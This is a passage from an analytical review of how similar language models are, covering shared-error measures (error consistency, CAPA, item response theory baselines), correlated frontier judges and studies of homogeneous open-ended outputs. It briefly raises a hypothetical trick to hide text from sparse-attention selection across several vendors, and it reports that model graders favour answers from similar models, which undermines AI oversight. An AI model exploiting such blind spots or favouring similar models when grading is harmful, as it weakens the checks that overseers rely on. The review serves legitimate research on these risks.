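However, some faults belong to a particular component. DeepSeek's engineers traced sudden jumps in V4's training error to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. A dense model has no router, so it can't have that fault. Labs can usually catch this kind of problem before release, but the same reasoning applies to faults that only show up in use. A model with sparse attention could miss a crucial sentence because its selection step skipped it, whereas a model that attends to every token in some of its layers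 would at least have had the sentence available.

This matters more when many labs adopt the same component. Raschka lists DeepSeek Sparse Attention on 14 cards from eight developers, including Mistral, Tencent, Baidu and Moonshot. If someone found a reliable way to hide text from the selection step, the same trick might work on several companies' models. A coarse table that records only that every model "has attention" would not show this shared risk.

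Architectural variety therefore probably protects more against faults in components than against mistakes learned from data. The weights should reflect which of these the analyst is worried about. One could estimate the weights by checking which rows best predict shared errors, but six models provide only 15 pairs, with each model appearing in five of them, which is too little data to fit seven weights with any confidence.

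### Open models as a guide to closed ones

The most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, and their developers may build them differently from any model in the table. Gemma is not a reliable guide even to Google's closed models, because its dense design with 31 billion parameters is practical for people with modest hardware, and a model that runs only in Google's data centres does not need to run on such hardware.

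Open developers may also be unusually similar to one another, because they can read each other's reports and reuse each other's code. Z.ai, InclusionAI and Upstage have all released models with Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention. Open developers also adopt ideas that closed labs publish. In its V4 report, DeepSeek credits OpenAI with two of the model's smaller techniques. Closed labs can borrow from open models too, but outsiders couldn't see it. The distances between open models don't show whether closed labs have converged on the same published designs or moved away from them using unpublished discoveries.

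## Testing whether models make the same mistakes

Outsiders can still compare closed models by giving them the same test and marking the answers. But it is hard to tell whether two models make the same mistakes, because every result depends on how much agreement the analyst expects by chance.

### Three measures of shared error

If two models are each 90% accurate and make their mistakes independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of questions. At 50% accuracy, the figure is only 50%. Raw agreement therefore rises as models improve, even if their mistakes are unrelated.

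Error consistency corrects for accuracy. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced it in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies. If two models that are each 90% accurate agree on 91% of questions, they score (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions.

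This measure does not account for which wrong answer each model gives. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at only that in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Their measure, joint-error agreement, is the share of the questions both models get wrong on which they choose the same wrong answer. If models picked at random among the wrong options, this would be 1/(K − 1) for questions with K options, or one third when there are four.

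Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined the two ideas in chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It has the same form as error consistency, but observed agreement is now the share of questions on which the models give the same answer, right or wrong. Expected agreement becomes

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (K − 1)

Suppose the two 90% models take a test with four options per question. They miss the same questions and pick the same wrong answer on 60% of them. They therefore give the same answer on 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 96% of all questions, while they would be expected to agree on 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 81.3% by chance. CAPA is (0.96 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) ≈ 0.79.

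The next table compares that pair with three others, all with 90% accuracy.

| Which questions they fail | Which wrong answers they give | Error consistency | Joint-error agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Random | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Independent | Same on 60% of joint errors | 0 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| The same questions | Random | 1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| The same questions | Same on 60% of joint errors | 1 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

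The models in the second row fail together on only 1% of questions, so each would be a useful check on the other. Their joint-error agreement is still 0.60, the same as for the pair in the last row, which always fail together. Joint-error agreement should therefore come with a figure for how often both models are wrong.

### Confidence and accuracy still affect CAPA

The table uses a simplified version of CAPA that considers only each model's top answer. The full version uses the probabilities that a model gives to all the options. Observed agreement is the average, over all questions, of

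Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. In expected agreement, the average probability that a model gives to the correct option replaces its accuracy. This helps with near-ties. If one model splits its probability 51% to 49% between two options and another splits it 49% to 51%, their top answers differ although the models are almost the same.

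But probabilities also make the score depend on confidence. If a model always gives 70% to the correct option and 10% to each of the other three, its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. Its expected agreement is also 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52, so CAPA is 0 even though the two models are identical. Two unsure models can therefore look less alike than two confident ones just because they are unsure. Closed models often don't provide these probabilities, so an analyst has to use the simplified version for them.

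CAPA also doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. According to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), pairs of models with equal agreement scores can have very different underlying correlations. In the paper's setup, a model passes each yes-or-no question when a hidden score clears a threshold, and the underlying correlation is between the two models' hidden scores. If that correlation is 0.5, the paper's formula gives a CAPA of 0.33 for two models with 50% accuracy, 0.25 at 90% and 0.12 at 99%. On a test that frontier models have nearly mastered, CAPA may therefore be low even when the models have a strong tendency to fail together.

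### What two leaderboards show

Goel and colleagues analyzed the answers of 130 open-weight models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects with up to ten options per question, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the models in its group that came from other developers.

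More accurate models had more similar errors on both tests, and in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. Greater confidence can't be the whole explanation, because error consistency and the simplified version of CAPA also rose. But the Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' answer probabilities showed no clear trend. Error similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models tuned to follow instructions, possibly because their developers used similar tuning data.

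The 130 models include Google's Gemma models but none from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the newest are from late 2024. They are therefore better evidence about open models of that period than about today's frontier labs.

Kim and colleagues used the same Hugging Face leaderboard and Stanford's HELM leaderboard, which includes many closed models. They ran a regression to find which features of a pair of models predicted its joint-error agreement. Accuracy is measured in standard deviations, so the accuracy rows show the effect of being one standard deviation above average.

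| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Average joint-error agreement | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Rate expected from random wrong answers | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Regression: starting value | 0.602 | 0.398 |
| Same company | +0.022 | +0.066 |
| Same base architecture | Not available | +0.076 |
| First model more accurate | +0.055 | +0.014 |
| Second model more accurate | +0.054 | +0.013 |
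| Extra if both are more accurate | +0.026 | +0.023 |

On HELM, the regression predicts agreement of 0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026 = 0.74 for two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and 0.62 for two average models from the same company. The order reverses on Hugging Face, where predicted agreement is 0.54 for two average models with the same company and architecture and 0.45 for two accurate models that share neither. The published standard errors are very small, but each model appears in dozens or hundreds of pairs, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

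Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, a model from the company Writer, stood out on HELM by giving the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

### Forecasts and judgements by frontier models

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested models from three of the leading labs (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 forecasting questions from the site Metaculus and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The outcomes dated from as early as 2019, so the models may have read about some of them in training. The study flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models were right and gave probabilities above 95% or below 5%. Removing these questions, 27.1% of the total, barely changed the average correlation, from 0.77 to 0.78.

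That check helps, although it would miss an outcome that only one or two of the models had seen. A bigger problem is that, on the 414 remaining questions, the models did little better than a forecaster who says 50% every time. Their Brier scores, which are the average squared errors of their forecasts, were between 0.212 and 0.248, and that forecaster would score 0.25. Much of the correlation between the models' errors may therefore arise because the errors on each question are measured against the same outcome. The study compares its result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 in human crowds, but that range comes from earlier research and may not be comparable. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't would be more informative, since every question in a group would then have the same outcome.

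*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) avoids the problem of leaked events by asking models to judge which of two answers is better. Six frontier models matched the official choice 89% of the time on average on RewardBench. Errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, but at only 0.07 between a frontier model and an open-weight one.

One way to interpret such figures is to ask how many independent judges would be as useful as the whole group. For n judges with an average error correlation of r, the answer is

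n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average correlation across all pairs of the six frontier judges was 0.44, so they were equivalent to 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44) ≈ 1.9 independent judges. Smaller models can be even more correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' estimates of unfamiliar quantities. With that correlation, 30 answers are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

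### Tempting answers and faulty answer keys

A chance rate of one third assumes that all three wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which test writers usually try to avoid. Suppose that on every question 75% of mistaken models choose one wrong option, and the rest divide evenly between the other two. Two models choosing independently would then match on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the questions they both got wrong. That is almost the average on HELM, even though the models have nothing in common here except a tendency to choose the same wrong option.

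Some tests do seem to contain very tempting wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Tieman and Markou allow for this by checking how often other models' wrong answers match on the same question. Their measure is also stricter than joint-error agreement, because it counts identical wrong answers as a share of all cases where at least one model is wrong. On this measure, the second pair in the earlier table would score 0.006/0.19 = 0.03, and the last pair would score 0.60.

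Models can also prefer certain positions, such as the first option. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounts for this by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves how often the model chooses each position. It used only 46 science questions, and one comparison between GPT-4.1 and Claude models was based on 12 shared wrong answers, too few for a statistically significant result.

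Sometimes the models agree because the test is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro and found seven questions on which at least 36 of them gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct.

Faulty answer keys matter more as models improve. If two models answer every question correctly but the key is wrong on 5% of them, both will score 95% and appear to share every error. Faulty keys could therefore account for some of the rise in similarity with capability and some of the correlation between frontier judges, but they are unlikely to explain everything. In the study of quantity estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average error on each question by only about 5%.

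### How question difficulty looks like similarity

All three measures treat every question on a test as equally hard. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models each have a 90% chance of answering any easy question correctly and a 10% chance for any hard one. They are both right or both wrong on 82% of the questions of each type. Each model has an overall accuracy of 50%, so the usual baseline for their agreement is also 50%. Their error consistency is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64, even though the models are unrelated.

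Differences in question difficulty could even explain why error consistency rises with capability. Very weak models guess on every question, whatever its difficulty, so their error consistency would be close to 0. Stronger models solve the easy questions and fail the hard ones, which would raise their error consistency to 0.64 in this example. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure and CAPA both ignore differences in difficulty.

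One member of that team, Nikhil Garg, later worked with Nathanael Jo and Manish Raghavan on a direct challenge to such measurements. The baseline that Jo and colleagues use is a null model, a statement of how often each model would succeed on each question if the models were independent. They build it with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In its simplest form,

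P(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability and dᵢ is how easy the question is. The discrimination aᵢ is how strongly success on the question depends on ability, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. With aᵢ = 1, a model of ability 0 has a 90% chance on a question with dᵢ = 1.28 and a 10% chance on one with dᵢ = −1.28. For a model of ability 1, the chances are 99% and 39%.

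A program finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit the answers. The analyst then scores each correct answer as 1 and each wrong one as 0, and subtracts the predicted probability of a correct answer to get the residual. A model that misses a question it had a 90% chance of getting right has a residual of −0.9, and one that misses a question it had a 10% chance of getting right has a residual of −0.1. If two models' residuals correlate strongly, the models have succeeded and failed together more often than ability and difficulty can explain.

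### The first experiment

Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the two leaderboards, covering 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face. They compared four baselines: joint-error agreement, CAPA, item response theory with every question equally difficult, and item response theory with difficulty varying by question. To account for tempting wrong answers, they treated each answer option as a separate item, so the 14,042 questions on HELM became 56,168 items.

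Models appeared strongly correlated under the first three baselines. When difficulty could vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Treating each question as a single item gave similar results.

The slightly negative values come from fitting a difficulty to each question and don't mean that the models avoided each other's mistakes. The fit makes the models' residuals on each question roughly cancel out. With m independent models, this pushes the average correlation to about −1/(m − 1), which is −0.014 for 72 models and −0.2 for six.

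Goel and colleagues had looked for an effect of difficulty and reached a different conclusion. They sorted questions by the share of models that answered correctly and found that average CAPA was much the same at each level, though slightly higher on the hardest questions. But they averaged across models of all abilities, so their results don't show whether the trend with capability would remain after correcting for difficulty. The two papers also partly agree, because Goel and colleagues' models all came from the Hugging Face leaderboard, where Jo and colleagues also conclude that some similarity remains after allowing for difficulty.

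### How similar models hide their similarity

The second experiment kept the baseline with varying difficulty but changed which models were in the data. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the models hardly seemed correlated, although they probably share much of their design and training. Correlations among OpenAI's models appeared as the researchers added models from other companies.

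For example, if the data contain only three copies of one model, all three are right or all three are wrong on every question, so the program estimates that some questions are extremely easy and the rest are extremely hard. Its predictions are then almost perfect, and the residuals are too close to zero to show a correlation. If the data also include an unrelated model that solves some of the questions the copies failed, the program estimates that those questions are less hard and predicts that every model has some chance of solving them. All three copies then do worse than predicted on the same questions, so their residuals correlate.

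To test this with models whose design they controlled, the researchers trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The random forests didn't seem correlated when the researchers analysed them alone. The correlations became visible as the researchers added two logistic regressions, 15 small neural networks and finally 25 artificial models whose successes were random.

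The low correlations on HELM could therefore mean that the models are independent once difficulty is taken into account, or that they are all so similar that their shared weaknesses make questions look difficult. Jo and colleagues can't tell which is right. They also prove that the estimated difficulties become less stable as the models or questions become more alike, so a set of near-identical frontier models would be a particularly bad sample for this test.

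The judging study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, partly solves this problem. It used the open-weight judges to measure how hard each comparison was, then adjusted the frontier judges' results for that difficulty. The correlation between the frontier judges stayed almost the same. Their results weren't used to measure difficulty, so their shared mistakes couldn't inflate the measurements. This is probably the best evidence here that models from different frontier labs share errors that ordinary difficulty doesn't explain. However, the adjustment would fail if some comparisons were hard only for more capable models, and the experiment doesn't identify why the models share errors.

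### A baseline that can explain anything

A null model can account for more than difficulty. Some models might be better at mathematics and others at reading, so an analyst could give each model two abilities, or ten, instead of one. Jo and colleagues prove that adding enough abilities will eliminate all remaining correlation, whatever the data.

With three AI models, there are eight possible patterns of success and failure on a question. A null model can reproduce the data exactly by sorting the questions into eight types, one for each pattern, and giving each AI model a success probability of 0 or 1 on each type. Once the question type is known, the AI models' results are also statistically independent, because nothing about them is uncertain. The same argument works for m AI models with 2ᵐ types. In the leaderboard data, the leftover correlations shrank towards zero as the number of abilities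 increased to 64.

A baseline that is too flexible can therefore make models look independent, and one that is too simple can make them look like a monoculture. Goodness of fit can't determine which baseline to use, because a more flexible one never fits worse.

### Why the two leaderboards lead to different conclusions

To interpret the remaining correlations, Jo and colleagues fitted a two-ability version to each leaderboard. On HELM, the models fell along a single line that closely followed overall accuracy, so one ability was enough to describe them. This could mean that the models were independent, or that the sample contained no models different enough to reveal what the others shared.

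On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that had little to do with accuracy. The researchers checked whether one cluster was better at some types of question and found no support for this. The clusters matched the models' contributors and families. A null model with two abilities would treat the effects of common origin as differences in ability, but those effects are part of what a study of monoculture is meant to detect. The researchers therefore rejected the two-ability model, kept the one-ability model, and concluded that the similarity it leaves unexplained on Hugging Face is real.

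To explain the difference, they suggest that HELM may lack variety because it contains only closed models. But elsewhere they describe it as including open-weight models, and Kim and colleagues mention two of Meta's Llama models in it. HELM may still have too little variety, but a lack of open-weight models can't be the whole reason.

### Choosing a null model

Jo and colleagues recommend three steps. First, the analyst should choose a varied set of models and questions, along with several reasonable null models, and justify each choice from theory rather than by how well it fits the data. Second, the analyst should compare the results across the null models. The conclusion is fairly safe if they agree, and if they don't, the third step is to look for the reason, as Jo and colleagues did with the two clusters on Hugging Face.

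The right baseline also depends on the purpose. An insurer may not want to remove the effect of difficulty. If every model gets a hard question wrong, all the insured customers will have a claim at the same time, whether or not the labs have anything in common. Much the same applies to an engineer choosing a second model to check the first. But someone who wants to know whether labs use similar methods needs to remove the effect of difficulty, because unrelated models would also do badly on hard questions.

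These methods need answers that a marker can score as right or wrong. Open-ended answers are harder to judge because free text has no agreed null model.

### What shared errors do in practice

Majority voting is a common way to combine several models' answers, but shared errors can make it useless. On the Colombian law test, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Part of that shortfall comes from giving weaker models an equal vote, but the models also tended to choose the same wrong answers.

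Shared errors also affect models that grade other models. Goel and colleagues had one of Alibaba's Qwen models grade written answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama model. But the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. Across nine graders, models more similar to the grader got higher grades, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

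If firms screen applicants with similar models, the same people may be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.75²⁰ = 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. Some of those rejections may have been correct, because the applicants were a poor fit for the job. In a related simulation, firms hired the strongest candidates when each used a recent model from a different company. The recent models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection of models, but their better accuracy more than made up for the loss of diversity.

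Gorecki and Hardt's *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) is more reassuring. They tested 50 open and commercial models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. They found that the models were similar but rarely all shut out the same person. Part of the difference may come from the simulated firms' quota, which forces each firm to turn away three quarters of applicants, however good they are.

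### Whether it matters which lab built the model

A study of labs can usefully compare pairs of models from the same lab with pairs from different labs. Difficult questions, tempting wrong answers and faulty answer keys affect both kinds of pair, so the comparison depends less on the choice of null model. If each lab built models in its own way, and this strongly influenced their mistakes, pairs from the same lab should share noticeably more errors.

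The evidence that related models make more similar mistakes is mixed. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 0.022 to a baseline similarity of 0.602. The frontier judges' errors correlated at 0.42 across providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. In the study of quantity estimates, models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. The effects were larger on the Hugging Face leaderboard, at 0.066 for the same company and 0.076 for the same architecture.

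Small differences between labs could mean that the labs use similar methods, or that the choices on which they differ have little effect on these tests. Goel and colleagues, for instance, doubt that changing the architecture alone would make errors much more diverse. A company's models may also span several years and quite different training methods, which would make pairs from the same company look less alike.

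Variation within a single model also limits comparisons between labs. Gorecki and Hardt found that rewording the prompt produced some diversity in one model's predictions. Two labs' models could therefore give different answers only because the analyst prompted them differently. Any comparison of labs should use several versions of each prompt and check how much a single model's answers vary across them.

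## Comparing answers to open-ended prompts

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sorted about 35,000 short queries to GPT-4 and found that three quarters allowed more than one valid answer. A request for a story or a slogan leaves models much more room to differ than a multiple-choice question does. But the answers can't be marked right or wrong, so the analyst has to compare how similar they are to one another.

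### From answers to distances

The usual procedure is to choose a set of prompts, give each one to every model many times, embed the answers, and average the distances between them. Repetition is necessary because models pick their words partly at random. Most of the studies below use a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities for the next word unchanged. Many also use a top-p of 0.9, which limits the choice to the most likely words that together make up 90% of the probability. The settings can't always be identical across labs. Anthropic advises against setting both temperature and top-p, so Schaeffer and colleagues set only the temperature for its models.

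The distance between two answers is 1 minus their cosine similarity. Within-model distance is the average over pairs of answers from one model to the same prompt, and between-model distance is the average over pairs with one answer from each of two models. With 50 answers per model, each prompt gives 1,225 pairs within a model and 2,500 between two models.

The between-model distance includes the random variation inside each model. If every embedding has a length of 1, then on average

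between-model distance = mean of the two within-model distances + ½ × (gap between the models' average embeddings)²

Suppose two models each have a within-model distance of 0.20, and the distance between them is 0.27. Only 0.07 of that comes from a difference between the models. If both become more repetitive and their within-model distances drop to 0.10, the between-model distance drops to 0.17, even though their average answers are as far apart as before. A study that reports only the between-model distance can't separate differences between the models from variation within each one.

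### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang and colleagues picked 100 open-ended queries, put them to more than 70 models, and reported 25 of the models in detail. They collected 50 answers to each query from each model and embedded them with an OpenAI model. In 79% of the model-query combinations, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8.

Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarity scores from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases, such as "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models also gave an identical motto for a self-help page, but that example isn't evidence about different labs because Alibaba developed both models.

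The researchers called this pattern an "Artificial Hivemind" and warned that it could make human thought more uniform. Their paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference (University of Washington Allen School, 2026).

Its best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe the 1,250 answers as forming two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues checked answers from 43 of the original models, they found a river in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, with the rest spread over many rarer comparisons. The answers were therefore very concentrated, but around one metaphor rather than two. Time was also one of the least varied of twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried on newer models, so this example makes the effect look stronger than it usually is.

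Another of the original measurements pools all 1,250 answers to a query and takes the 50 most alike. On average, these came from about eight different models. The number could be as low as one if each model had its own distinct way of answering, and would average about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Nobody has worked out what number to expect from 25 models that different labs built independently.

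### A stricter baseline

Jiang and colleagues judged whether a similarity of 0.8 is high by comparing it with the similarity between answers to different prompts, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this baseline is far too low. One such pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen. Almost any two sensible answers to the same prompt would be more similar than that, whoever wrote them.

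The researchers built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To find these pairs for 50 prompts, they used a clustering program to group the answers by their embeddings and kept pairs from different groups. For 15 prompts, a language model read the answers and labelled the main idea in each, without using embeddings.

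| | Clustering | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Median similarity of pairs with different ideas | 0.723 | 0.703 |
| Share of these pairs above 0.7 | 61% | 54% |
| Share of these pairs above 0.8 | 32% | 20% |

A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea, though some of the original effect remains. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, which is 1.9 times the rate under clustering and 3.1 times the rate under labelling.

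However, that 61.2% comes from a test of how much each model repeats itself, while the stricter baseline pools answers from all 43 models. The remaining effect is therefore better evidence of repetition within models than of similarity between labs. The original averages for different models start at 0.71, about the level of two answers with different ideas.

The stricter baseline could also be too strict, because it consists entirely of answers written by models. If all the models share a style that people don't, that style counts as normal. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

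Jiang and colleagues provided the data for the reanalysis but don't seem to have published a reply. They concede in their paper that the river and weaver description may be too simple, and that embeddings may not capture every kind of creative variation.

### Comparing models with people

The obvious remedy is to collect human answers to the same prompts, but this has become difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers to three prompts but dropped the results because they suspected AI had written most of the submissions.

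In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) took 390 prompts in 13 languages from an existing collection of conversations written by volunteers. Each prompt had about three human answers, and the researchers collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 open-weight models. They used the same OpenAI embedding model as the two earlier studies, so the results of all three can go in one table, although the prompts and languages differ.

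| Pairs of answers | Similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different people | 0.657 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, models' answers with different ideas | 0.70–0.72 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.750 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.71–0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
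| Same prompt, same model | 0.857 | Davey and colleagues |

The similarity between different models' answers is 0.64 above the baseline for unrelated answers, but only 0.093 above the similarity between different people's answers. Most of the similarity in the original study probably comes from answering the same prompt, but the models do seem more alike than people. They were more alike in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque, which many of the models handle poorly.

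Comparing one model with several people gives a larger gap, of 0.200, but is less useful for studying labs. A person can't answer the same prompt 50 times from scratch, so the human figure always includes differences between people.

Length could explain part of the gap, because the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. Davey and colleagues repeated the within-model comparison with every answer cut to 500 characters, and with other embedding models, and the gap remained. They didn't run those checks on the between-model comparison, which is the one that matters here. The models they tested also came from only five open-weight families.

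In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) tested closed models too, and did not use similarity thresholds. They took 44 writing prompts from Reddit, along with popular human stories of 200 to 300 words, and had ten models write stories from the same prompts. Judges then read one story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative.

Human judges read a story by a model and chose which of two other stories was more similar to it. When the choice was between a story by a different model and one by a person, they picked the model's story 91% of the time. When it was between a second story by the same model and one by a different model, they picked the same model's story 89% of the time. The models' stories therefore had a lot in common, but each model's stories were most similar to one another.

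The human judges saw only 100 sets of stories, so Thennal D K and Hatzel used automated judges for larger tests, with similar results. The design doesn't show how large a difference is, because a judge who picks the closer story 91% of the time could be responding to a small but consistent difference. Stories that became popular on Reddit may also be more unusual than most human writing, which would exaggerate the contrast.

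Similar results come from standard creativity tests. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites work by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers were much more alike than people's, even after the researchers accounted for differences in structure.

If there are no human answers, the base model, before post-training, can also serve as a baseline. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked models from eight open-weight families for solutions to climate change, using 64 wordings of the question. They sorted the key terms in the answers into 48 topics and compared how often each topic came up before and after post-training. This shows which solutions post-training makes more or less common, so it is more informative than a single similarity score. But it measures change within each family, and outsiders can't apply it to closed models whose base versions are unavailable.

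### What embeddings leave out

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, checked whether embedding similarity matches people's judgements. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for overall similarity, with three ratings for each pair. A day later, they rated the same pairs separately for similarity in meaning and in form (such as layout and sentence construction).

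Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.417 with people's ratings of meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence did better, at 0.606, although with only 90 pairs some of the difference could be chance. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.140 with the ratings of form, which was not statistically significant. Yet form was related to people's overall ratings even when meaning was held equal, though less strongly than meaning was.

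One pair of answers explained what a linear graph is in mathematics. The first gave a correct definition, while the second gave a wrong one that contradicted its own example. Their embedding similarity was 0.852, but the typical rating for overall similarity was 2 out of 5. An analyst looking for shared mistakes would want to know that only one answer was wrong, which the embedding score does not show.

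Embeddings can also vary more without the answers containing more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for metaphors on twelve topics, then asked again, telling them to write as a poet known for startling images. The effective number of directions in which the embeddings varied rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas, as labelled by a language model, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be due to chance.

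To compare models on more than embeddings, Qiu and colleagues used 25 measures of content, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. They collected at least 30 usable answers from each of 18 models to 279 prompts, after removing any instructions about format from the prompts. Because the measures have different units, they put each one on a common scale:

N = (random distance − between-model distance) / (random distance − within-model distance)

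The random distance comes from pairs drawn from all prompts and models. N is 1 if two different models are as close as two answers from the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as a random pair. For embeddings,

N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) ≈ 0.905

The same formula gives 0.242 for whether an answer uses headers. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt differed on this 8% of the time, compared with 40% for different models and 51% for random pairs. The table gives some of the other results, which Qiu and colleagues calculated from unrounded distances.

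| Measure | Within models | Between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
| Overlap in short runs of words (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock closing phrase | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

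Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that models say similar things in different words is fair, but the 0.905 needs careful interpretation because the random pairs mostly answer different prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues criticised this same easy baseline. Putting Davey and colleagues' figures into the formula, with a random distance of 0.89, gives about 0.86 for different models and 0.73 for different people. This comparison is rough because it combines two sets of prompts, but human answers alone can evidently produce a fairly high N for embeddings.

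The low scores for headers and closing phrases show that models have distinct habits, but those habits may have little to do with whether the models share weaknesses. For example, two models could give a customer the same bad financial advice even if only one of them puts it under a header.

Some tasks allow a direct count of shared content. Kayser-Bril (2025), in *Are all LLMs the same?*, asked models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for lists of 200 dates in world history and matched the events by date. On average, two ChatGPT lists had 18 events in common out of 100, while a ChatGPT list and a Gemini list had 14, so switching companies made only a modest difference. Two lists from the same model also had little in common, though the high embedding scores might suggest otherwise. The test has no human baseline, and people would also tend to choose famous dates.

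### Two studies of change over time

Studies seem to disagree about whether models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) found that models from different providers were converging. Qiu and colleagues found that models were becoming more like themselves, but less like one another on most of the measures that changed.

| | Patel and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
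|---|---|---|
| Models | 68 from 12 providers, about half of them closed | 15 from five open-weight families |
| Release dates | March 2023 to July 2026 | 2024 to 2026, one per family per year |
| Answers per prompt | 1 | At least 30 |
| Measures | Embedding distance | 25, including embedding distance |
| Within-model distance | Not measured | Fell on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly |
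| Between-model distance | Fell | Rose on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly |

Patel and colleagues used the 100 queries from *Artificial Hivemind* and a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of ten everyday objects. They divided the release dates into nine periods and measured the distance between models from different providers in the same period. They then fitted a straight line:

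average distance = α + β × period

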